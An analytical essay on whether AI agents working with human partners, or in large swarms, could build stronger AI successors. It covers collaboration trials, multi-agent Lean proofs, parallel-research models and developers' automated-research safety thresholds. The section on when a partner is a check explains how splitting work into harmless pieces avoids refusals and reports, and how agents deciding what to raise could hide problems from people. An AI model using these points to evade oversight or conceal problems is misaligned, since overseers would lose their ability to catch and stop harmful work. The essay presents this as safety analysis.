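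Despite this average loss, the combination tended to beat both partners where people had been better than the AI. Where the AI had been better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. The losses were concentrated in decision tasks, such as judging whether an image is fake, in which both partners answer the same question and the person has to decide whose answer to trust. In the five-skill example, the partner does only the step that the system can't do, so the average loss in these experiments is weak evidence against that arrangement. The experiments also predate agents that can work for hours.

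In a METR trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and chose at random whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

In February 2026 METR reported on a larger follow-up trial. Using AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the true benefit was probably larger, because many developers had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Neither trial tested the AI without a developer.

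Trials with novices are closer to the case of a capable system with a partner who knows little. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those without on biology questions answered at a computer, but the models alone often did better still.

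Bean and colleagues (2026) found a large loss of this kind in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do. The language models alone named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used whatever sources it liked. People left out details when describing the problem and didn't always pick up the right suggestion from the reply.

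A loss that large would reduce the benefit in the five-skill example but not cancel it. If only 36% of otherwise successful attempts (roughly 35 divided by 95) still succeeded after the exchange between partner and system, the chance of success would fall from 59% to 21%, still over 30 times the original 0.7%. Experts who have worked with a system for months presumably lose less. All three novice trials used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may be better at prompting users for missing information.

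### Anthropic's two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

The largest projects in which people directed many agents are in mathematics. Most use Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean version in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens.

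People contributed very little during the run. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, they sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Two instructions from Anthropic researcher Tianyi Peng were "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon." The agents checked one another's statements before trying to prove them and caught several false ones early. A year earlier, people still did much of this work. In a September 2025 Lean community discussion, Auguste Poiroux said that people on one AI formalization project had refined the plan whenever the agent struggled and had checked the critical statements by hand.

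People had contributed far more before the run began. The agents followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument and adapted 106 files from earlier human-led projects. They also depended on Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and Shuze Chen built with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha, according to DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University. Claude's first attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. Prove2Me kept a graph of every statement and what it depended on, so that an agent could see what was ready to prove. The agents already had the mathematical ability, but without the platform they couldn't organize themselves well enough to use it.

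In November, Anthropic repeated the project without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing the work. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reports that one lead agent and 999 helpers finished in 28.7 hours with a third of the output tokens. The agents had ordinary programming tools and an empty shared database. In the first ten minutes, the lead set up tables in the database for handing out tasks, sharing notes and recording finished work, according to *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT.

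The lead also set priorities, as Peng had done in August. After 27 minutes it postponed 47 statements that helpers considered too hard for the time available. It moved nearly all the helpers to the remaining ten, which they proved in about 70 minutes. The hardest part was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, which one agent had estimated had less than a 1% chance of being finished. Late in the run the lead assigned about 750 helpers to it. They split it into 2,418 smaller problems, nested up to ten levels deep, and finished it 18 minutes before Lean confirmed the whole proof.

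The second team also had human help. Anthropic gave it a list of 60 statements to prove, which already broke the theorem into 59 milestones. The team also received the definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas that the first run had proved. Engineers gave each agent its own virtual machine after finding that more than half of their 100-agent runs on a single machine had to be stopped or restarted. The second team had a newer model and far more agents than the first, so the comparison can't show how much any one change contributed.

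Still, the two runs show how a system can stop needing a partner in two ways. First, the partner's work can be saved. A list of milestones takes judgement to write, but any later team can read it. Second, the next model can do what the partner did. In August, Claude agents couldn't formalize the theorem without a human-built platform to organize them, but by November they could.

### Axiom and the classification of finite simple groups

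The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, the mathematical structures that describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of the proof, about 43.1 million lines long. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) adds that the project was divided into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

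Outside experts became important when the published proof turned out to be wrong. The work exposed 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record, the most serious of which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu reports that a 1986 proof of this theorem relied on a claim that fails for one particular group. To close the gap, Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to prove a new theorem, which builds on work Solomon published in 1976.

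This resembles the five-skill example, since the agents could handle nearly all of a 15,000-page argument and experts joined where the literature was no help. But nobody has reported whether the agents would eventually have found the same repair without Lyons and Solomon. Axiom's account also doesn't separate its staff's decisions from the agents', so the size of the human contribution is unknown.

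Axiom's agents no longer need some of the guidance its staff once gave them. In November the company announced a Lean version of the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebraic geometry and related fields. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that a Lean expert on the staff at first taught the agents a sense of taste. According to Axiom's chief executive, Carina Hong, the agents later picked it up on their own. The staff still imposed a loose hierarchy, within which the agents found their own tasks.

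### Buckmaster, Alpöge and the choice of approach

In the Fermat and Axiom projects, the agents had a human proof to follow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge used AI on problems that nobody had solved, and their main contribution was deciding where to look for a solution. In September 2026 they released proofs that several equations of fluid flow, including the Euler equations, can break down under a smooth outside force. They used an approach that, according to Scientific American, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had originally developed. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that the arguments contained significant AI input and that Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking them into an acceptable form.

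Two months later they removed the outside force, working with Matei Coiculescu on the Euler equations and by themselves on Navier–Stokes. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the Navier–Stokes strategy as one of the expected paths. The proof first builds an approximate solution numerically, one that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, and then shows rigorously that an exact solution lies nearby. Specialists therefore already knew of a promising route, and the difficulty lay in carrying it out. (OpenAI's staff had also guided its own Navier–Stokes run, and the European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that the company's paper credits mathematicians and AI models working together.)

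In Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, the human partner fell behind the system. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in those parts and that his summary of them might make no sense.

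He could therefore contribute to a proof that he couldn't fully judge, because Lean checked it. Where such a verifier exists, people no longer have to assess each partial result. They mostly choose a problem, and perhaps an approach, and afterwards confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Lean can't confirm that, and agents on Left to Solve have produced valid proofs of problems that somebody had stated incorrectly.

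These successes are a selective sample, because people rarely announce projects in which they directed many agents and made no progress. Small human contributions are also unusually effective in mathematics, which needs no laboratory and has an excellent verifier. In work without such a verifier, people would have to spend more time judging many more intermediate results.

### When is a partner also a check?

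Human speed is one of the limits on a system that needs people. If the 1,000-agent Fermat team had waited an hour for someone to approve the proof of each of its 60 statements, the waiting would have added 60 hours to a run of less than 29. Anyone who wants the result quickly therefore has a reason to remove such stops. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) observes that current institutions rest on the assumption that oversight at human speed is enough.

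People can also refuse, but a single refusal matters only if nobody else will do the job. Suppose nine in ten people would refuse a request, independently of one another. If the system asks 22 people, the chance that at least one agrees is about 90%. Refusal is a much stronger barrier when only three people have the necessary skill, or when one company controls the machines needed.

Whoever asks many people for help risks being reported, because any of them may notice what the project is for. If each of the 22 people has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 68%. More copies of the same model add less of this risk, since they are likely to react in the same way. But refusals and reports depend on people understanding the request. If each person sees only a harmless piece, almost everybody may agree and nobody may report anything.

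A partner is therefore a check only if they know enough about the aim to recognize a bad result, are willing to object, and have the time and authority to stop the work. The system must also be unable to carry on with somebody else. A technician who sees only one piece of the work, or an expert who wants the project to succeed at any cost, supplies something the system lacks but does not act as a check. Peng was a check on whether the August run should continue, since he could presumably have stopped it at any moment, but Lean checked whether the mathematics was right.

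A person can move from one role to the other during a project. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes an engineering leader who brought in people and agents to work through a large backlog. At first, people reviewed every decision the agents made and marked those that needed human input. They then taught the agents to bring those decisions to people directly, and over time the leader gave the agents harder work and less guidance. He also coached the agents to treat human attention as scarce, for example by collecting questions so that someone could answer them all at once.

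This is a sensible way to run a software team, and the agents had to earn trust through repeated successes. But people who had seen every decision now saw mainly those that an agent chose to raise. If the agents fail to recognize a problem, or have a reason to hide it, the people may go on supplying goals, money and access without knowing there is anything to object to.

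## Does more combined effort produce a stronger optimizer?

Building a stronger optimizer, unlike proving theorems, depends heavily on experiments, which take chips and time. Each discovery also tends to make the next one harder. Economists have a model of research that includes both factors, and people who forecast AI progress have used it to estimate how fast AI systems could improve AI.

### How much research 10,000 agents do

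In this model, the effective research effort of N people or agents working at the same time is N^λ. The parallelization exponent λ (lambda) is 1 if they lose nothing by working in parallel, but it is usually between 0 and 1. For example, 10,000 agents count as 100 if λ is 0.5, as 251 if it is 0.6, and as 631 if it is 0.7.

Suppose a project would take one agent ten years. Ten thousand agents would finish it in about 37 days if λ = 0.5 and in about 6 days if λ = 0.7. They would use more labour in total, which at λ = 0.5 would be 1,000 agent-years instead of ten.

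Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that much of the loss comes from duplication. A company that doubles its workers and machines can at least double its output, but two research teams that write the same paper have produced only one useful paper.

Toby Ord estimates that λ is 0.5 to 0.7 for swarms (large groups of agents working in parallel) running GPT-5.6 Sol, which he says closely matches economists' estimates for human teams. Understanding AI, the newsletter that quotes him, does not describe his method. One way to estimate λ is to time a group and a single agent on the same job. If N agents finish s times as fast, λ is ln s / ln N. In Zarov's experiments, nine agents (a chief executive and eight specialists) scored about as well as a single agent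 in a third of the time, which gives ln 3 / ln 9, or 0.5. This is the bottom of Ord's range, but it comes from a different model and mostly from tasks other than research.

Neither figure shows what 10,000 agents would do, because N^λ keeps growing however large N gets. Trammell, an economist at the research organization Epoch AI, thinks such unlimited growth is implausible. He points out that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, since somebody has to find, build and test each improvement. He proposes that the limit is either the number of researchers or the "parallelization technology" for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work, whichever is scarcer. If this technology could keep only 500 agents usefully busy, then at λ = 0.6 a group of 10,000 would count as 42 rather than 251.

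Trammell expects agents to be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same weights and context, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He thinks this could raise the ceiling a great deal when machines take over research, but only once. After that, further increases would depend on inventing better ways to organize agents, which is itself a research problem.

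### Chips, waiting and harder ideas

Adding agents doesn't add chips, so an AI company has to divide its computing power between agents that think up experiments and the experiments themselves. The share of OpenAI's research computing that went to its own coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months before the release of GPT-5.6, according to an announcement quoted by thezvi in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*.

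How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose the two contribute equally, so that the pace of research is the square root of the product of effective effort and computing power. With λ = 0.6 and a fixed number of chips for experiments, 10,000 agents would then work about 16 times as fast as one. If thinking can't replace experiments at all, more agents add nothing once all the chips are in use.

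Experiments also take serial time, which, as Trammell notes, only better technology such as faster chips would shorten.

The model also has to allow for ideas that get harder to find. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much AI work a fixed set of chips can do. The growth rate of A is then

c · N^λ / A^β,

where c is a constant and β measures how quickly further improvements get harder. Once agents do all the research, the growth of A also affects N, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many agents. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies effective effort by 2^λ and the difficulty of the next doubling by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. With λ = 0.5, twice as many agents provide 41% more effective effort, so the loop accelerates only if each doubling is less than 41% harder than the one before.

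Whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion, in which it improves itself at an accelerating pace, depends on λ/β, so a λ of 0.5 doesn't settle the question. Researchers can estimate this ratio without knowing either λ or β. If software has improved at a steady rate, N^λ must have grown just fast enough to offset A^β, so λ/β equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of N.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) relies on this comparison. It concludes that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, which would put λ/β above 1. The first systems that fully automate AI development could then produce dramatically more advanced ones within months, even on a fixed set of chips. Forethought's researchers expect two obstacles to slow progress: the limited computing power for experiments and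 the months it can take to train each new generation.

Trammell thinks the comparison is useful but incomplete, because it draws on a period when the number of researchers grew gradually, whereas automation could multiply them very quickly. If the tools for coordinating agents improve as fast as effective effort grows, Forethought's conclusion stands. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than the software itself, the explosion happens later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. Ord is more doubtful, and said in a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't cause one.

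### Naam's case that swarms buy speed

The futurist Ramez Naam argued on the blog Noahpinion in October 2026 that these models overestimate what large groups can do. He accepts that parallel agents solve many problems faster, but he reads the experiments as showing that their ability to solve harder problems grows at most with the logarithm of their number and may stop growing.

The table shows how much the two kinds of growth eventually differ. In the last column, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same amount, which equals the gain from the first tenfold increase when λ = 0.6.

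| Agents | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.7 | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 25 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 251 | 631 | 13 |
| 1 billion | 31,600 | 251,000 | 2.0 million | 28 |

If effective effort grows logarithmically with the number of agents, going from 10,000 agents to 20,000 adds 7% to it, and going from one billion to two billion adds 3%. If each doubling of software efficiency takes, say, 10% more research than the last, these gains are too small to keep up, and the feedback loop between more efficient software and more agents slows down.

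Naam contrasts this with the assumptions of several forecasts. In the illustrative model in Forethought's paper, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, which means λ = 1. He also cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues in which doubling effective research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. Effective labour need not double when the number of agents does. If it did, λ would be about 1.4, and 10,000 agents would count as more than 300,000.

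Naam also points out that token use per researcher at OpenAI rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose 1.6-fold. The exponent would be about 0.1 if tokens measured effort and experiments measured progress, but both are poor measures. Token use rises when models reason for longer, even if no more agents are running. The supply of chips limits the number of experiments, and agents may help researchers choose better experiments rather than run more. When OpenAI reported a 22-fold rise in its internal use of agents, it cautioned that such numbers do not measure research progress on their own.

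Test scores are a doubtful guide to research output for other reasons too. Many tests have a maximum score, so their curves have to flatten. Most of the experiments on groups count only the best final answer, whereas research accumulates. A hundred separate changes that each make training 1% more efficient would together make it 2.7 times as efficient, if they are compatible, and none of them needs to be hard to discover. Many agents can share the work of finding them. Some of that work will be wasted, and Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts more loss and repetition as companies put more agents and computing power into a problem, which in the economists' model means a lower λ.

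Naam himself makes a similar distinction. He thinks parallel agents can help automate a search through design choices but seem far less useful for conceptual breakthroughs, which he expects self-improvement to need before it can sustain itself. He tentatively estimates that the present feedback loop is five to ten times too weak for self-sustaining improvement. His argument about swarms therefore implies a limit on what they can build only to the extent that a stronger optimizer needs a new idea rather than many small improvements to old ones.

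### Turning speed into capability

Even if a swarm gains only speed, faster AI research can lead to more capable models. Understanding AI notes that agents running experiments on how to improve AI make the next model smarter without getting smarter themselves. Noam Brown of OpenAI, who gave the swarm little credit for the Navier–Stokes proof, doesn't expect swarms to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, though he didn't rule out a threefold speed-up.

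Suppose a company trains a better model every year, and a swarm of AI agents makes its research, including the training runs, three times as fast. After one year, the company has the model it would otherwise have had after three. An evaluator who tested only the agents in the swarm would find them no more capable than they were at the start.

This reply doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Naam asks whether improvement can sustain itself over many rounds, but a mild optimizer has a successor problem as soon as it builds one strong optimizer, which can happen even if improvement is slowing down. For example, if λ = 0.5 and β = 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the next takes 8.5 and the one after that takes 12. The software is then eight times as efficient after a little over two years, even though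 progress slowed throughout.

The reply does depend on the swarm having chips for experiments and someone to use what it learns to train a model. A swarm that answers customers' questions has neither, however fast it works. Speed also can't supply an idea that every copy would miss, as Vinge argued with his example of a dog's mind run at high speed.

Understanding AI gives two reasons why λ for AI research could be higher than Ord's range. Companies are getting better at training agents to work together, and much AI research consists of the kind of task on which Park's teams did best, long ones where agents could check their progress.

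In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) question whether the improvement has to come from a new model. They argue that intelligence has always grown through better forms of social organization. Language let people build on knowledge without rediscovering it, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy, but the accounting system as a whole worked. They expect AI to grow in the same way, through agents that split into copies, divide a problem among themselves and recombine the results.

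On this view, the stronger optimizer might be a better-organized group of existing models, requiring no new training. The group would count as a successor if a mild optimizer started it. That fits the second Fermat run, in which the lead agent organized 999 others within minutes.

The essay contains little evidence about how much organization adds, though. Its main experimental support is a study of two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose written reasoning contains something like a debate between different points of view. Evans and colleagues report that encouraging this debate made the models more accurate. But the debate took place inside single models, and if one instance can already produce such a debate, a second instance may add less than a second person would.

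Copies of one model also lack the variety that human institutions benefit from. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did, because the hundred would have had such similar biases. He expects this to change as developers learn to make agents differ from one another, and thinks AI teams could eventually be more varied than human ones.

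### What single agents manage in AI research

Tests of AI research mostly give the whole job to one agent. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 36 tasks. Seven tasks involved developing a model, 15 improving a computer system, 10 solving puzzles and challenges, and 4 writing fast programs for graphics chips. In each task, the agent had between 2 and 12 hours to improve a working but deliberately poor program. An automatic verifier scored the result from 0 to 1, using the starting program and an expert's solution as reference points. Every model attempted every task three times, for a total of 756 runs.

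Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 on average scores but only 0.122 when Li and colleagues counted each model's best attempt out of three. The weaker models could often reach a good solution, but less reliably, so running several copies closes part of the gap between weak and strong models.

Li and colleagues also scored separate parts of the work. The agents were good at turning an idea into a working program, scoring 0.88 to 0.97, but less good at choosing directions that led quickly to a strong solution, scoring 0.47 to 0.61. The model-development tasks come closest to building an optimizer. On these, the agents nearly always produced something that ran, but they had more trouble keeping their gains and recovering from changes that made things worse than on any other kind of task.

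Li and colleagues had language models judge whether the best of the three solutions for each model and task used a new approach. Only 3 of these 252 solutions were judged new, and the others mainly adapted or combined established techniques. The researchers conclude that current agents are closer to engineering optimizers than to fully autonomous researchers.

A rate of 3 in 252 is low for one agent, but a large group could still produce many new approaches. If the rate held for every run, 10,000 runs would produce about 120 and cost $165,000 at GPT-5.5's average price of $16.50 per run. The rate might not hold, since all three new approaches could have come from the same kind of task, and a new approach isn't necessarily useful. But where a program can score the results, somebody could use the scores to pick out the useful ones.

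A strong successor may not need a new method. Engineers build powerful optimizers out of known techniques, and these agents were good at adapting and combining such techniques. So the results suggest that one agent has limited ability to invent new methods within 12 hours, but they are much weaker evidence that an agent couldn't assemble an optimizer stronger than itself. Li and colleagues ran the tests between June and July 10, 2026, and companies have released stronger models since.

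Groups of agents also share experience, which can mislead them. When Li and colleagues gave agents experience from other tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017. Within a task, earlier attempts usually helped the next one, but they could also lead the agent to carry over a wrong conclusion or keep working on a mediocre solution.

MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which more time did not turn agents into independent researchers. The agents received six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' authors graded their work 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing,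 were poor at backing out of dead ends, and responded without much imagination to flaws in the research design. More copies might help with the dead ends, but not with poor judgement that they all share. The study covered only two papers, so its results may not generalize.

### What a company does with its agents

Agents at an AI company work under better conditions, with colleagues, chips and people who know what is worth trying. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's research and development Claude carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

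Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involved. Claude "leads" at level 4, where it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, it does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area had reached level 5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that Anthropic is not suggesting that Claude can build its successor on its own.

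Anthropic's own models produced the estimate by rating Slack messages and other internal records, and the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to assess AI's work. The estimate measures a share of the work, not of the progress. If the 26% took no time and the rest continued at its old speed, the company would work only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If the 26% included all the easy tasks and none of the decisive ones, the improvement in its models could be even smaller.

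Supervision also works differently at this scale. The person who set a task may follow it closely, but nobody could follow the roughly 30,000 agents that were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed records afterwards and passed about 50 of the most serious cases a week to people.

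Progress is harder to measure than work. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. It warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

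Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals don't make a whole company faster by the same factor. Some of the gap between 12 and 2 probably comes from optimistic answers, and some from work that waits for chips, training runs or other people. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

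METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding. The finding fits poorly with Naam's expectation of steep diminishing returns. Outsiders can't check it well, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

People still did much of the important work. METR found that Anthropic's researchers use AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In a response quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That limit applies to Claude working without people, but Claude together with Anthropic's staff and chips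 already builds stronger optimizers, since the company trained several new models in 2026 alone.

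## What do existing safety rules set their limits on?

In November 2026 Anthropic published two conclusions, a day apart, about whether it had reached its own threshold for AI-driven research. It wrote in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that the model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. It told investors in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that the company had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the conclusions are compatible, since the first covers only Mythos 5.2 and the second covers the progress Anthropic expects to make as a company.

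Other developers' policies, and the laws that build on them, define their limits in other units. Depending on the text, the unit is one worker's job, a team's work, a company's pace or the computing power used to train a model.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version that took effect on July 8, the threshold for automated AI research is met if Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation.

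The replacement test doesn't specify a number of copies or a length of run, but its cost ceiling works as a rough budget. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, the replacement may cost up to $5 million. At $50 per million output tokens, the price behind Willison's estimate for the Navier–Stokes proof, that buys 100 billion tokens. An instance writing 50 tokens per second produces about 1.6 billion a year, so the ceiling allows roughly 63 instances per researcher, running continuously. If the price fell to a tenth, the ceiling would allow 630. A model could therefore cross the threshold with no change to its weights, just because it became cheaper to run.

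A system meets the test only if it needs no human researchers. One that does nine tenths of the work and needs people for the rest would not meet it, however much it sped up the research. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its case on automated research inadequate, partly because it neglected the acceleration AI could cause before automating everything.

The acceleration test does cover people and AI working together. Anthropic illustrates it with a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold increase in effective compute. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would ordinarily take three years.

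The researchers would have to speed up by even more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so algorithms advance three times as fast only if labour becomes nine times as effective. Cotra estimates that the speed-up needed by now is about tenfold, because the easier ideas run out sooner at the higher pace. That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Matching a tenfold speed-up by adding researchers would take about 46 times as many of them at λ = 0.6.

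A threshold set at twice the productivity of researchers would thus be much easier to reach than one set at twice the rate of progress. Readers of the policy's February 2026 version could not tell which Anthropic meant. Anthropic (2026) explains in its change log that it reworded the threshold in April to make clear that it meant the rate of progress.

Anthropic has changed the unit its policy uses to set limits more than once. An early version included a test defined by length of work, using tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 Anthropic introduced one threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research and another for dramatically accelerating progress. By February 2026 it was reporting that it could rule out that its models had reached the entry-level threshold only through judgements more subjective than it would like. Later that month it rewrote the policy and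 stopped using one junior researcher's job as the unit.

Anthropic describes human help more precisely in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches that threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programmes. The limit therefore covers a group that includes people, and it specifies the skill they lack. The threshold for AI research has no comparable description.

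OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI will not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. It also requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model.

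The High level measures how much a model adds to what people can do, so it already refers to a group, but OpenAI applies it to one model at a time. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the system card in which OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and that GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, does not. OpenAI's researchers could use both models, so the finding about Sol limits only what Sol contributes by itself, not what a team using both can do.

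*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay on the Critical level, objects that OpenAI never explains how a superhuman research scientist would differ from today's narrow superhuman performance. It adds that outside organizations tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, while self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator. Without a definition, it is also unclear whether a thousand mediocre copies that together outperformed the best human scientist would count as a "research-scientist agent."

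Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, defines its automation level by the work of a team. A model reaches that level when it can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. It reaches a separate acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both levels as not reached. The company put the chance of a reported crossing by late 2027 at roughly 30%.

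Google DeepMind's test is whether AI can replace one team, which takes fewer skills than replacing a whole research staff, as Anthropic's test requires. But Google DeepMind's cost limit is stricter, since it allows only about the same cost as the people replaced, while Anthropic allows five times as much. A system that needs many copies to do a researcher's work might therefore be too expensive to meet Google DeepMind's test but still meet Anthropic's.

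### Testing a job or measuring progress

These thresholds combine a forward-looking test of whether a system could do a certain job, such as that of a research team, with a measure of whether progress has sped up. OpenAI calls these two halves of its Critical threshold a leading and a lagging indicator.

An evaluator can run a forward-looking test before anyone relies on the system, but has to choose the tasks, scaffold and budget, and may set the budget too low. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n sampling. Tests can also become too easy as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document of that name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the results to be very informative.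 Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction.

An outcome measure needs no budget, because it includes the contribution of every copy, hour, chip and employee, but its results come late. The scores of Anthropic's models began to rise about twice as fast around October 2025, yet the company's August 2026 risk report still concluded that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but judged it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. On November 10, about 13 months after the change in pace, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic admitted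 it had not always recognized such accelerations promptly and might fail to do so again.

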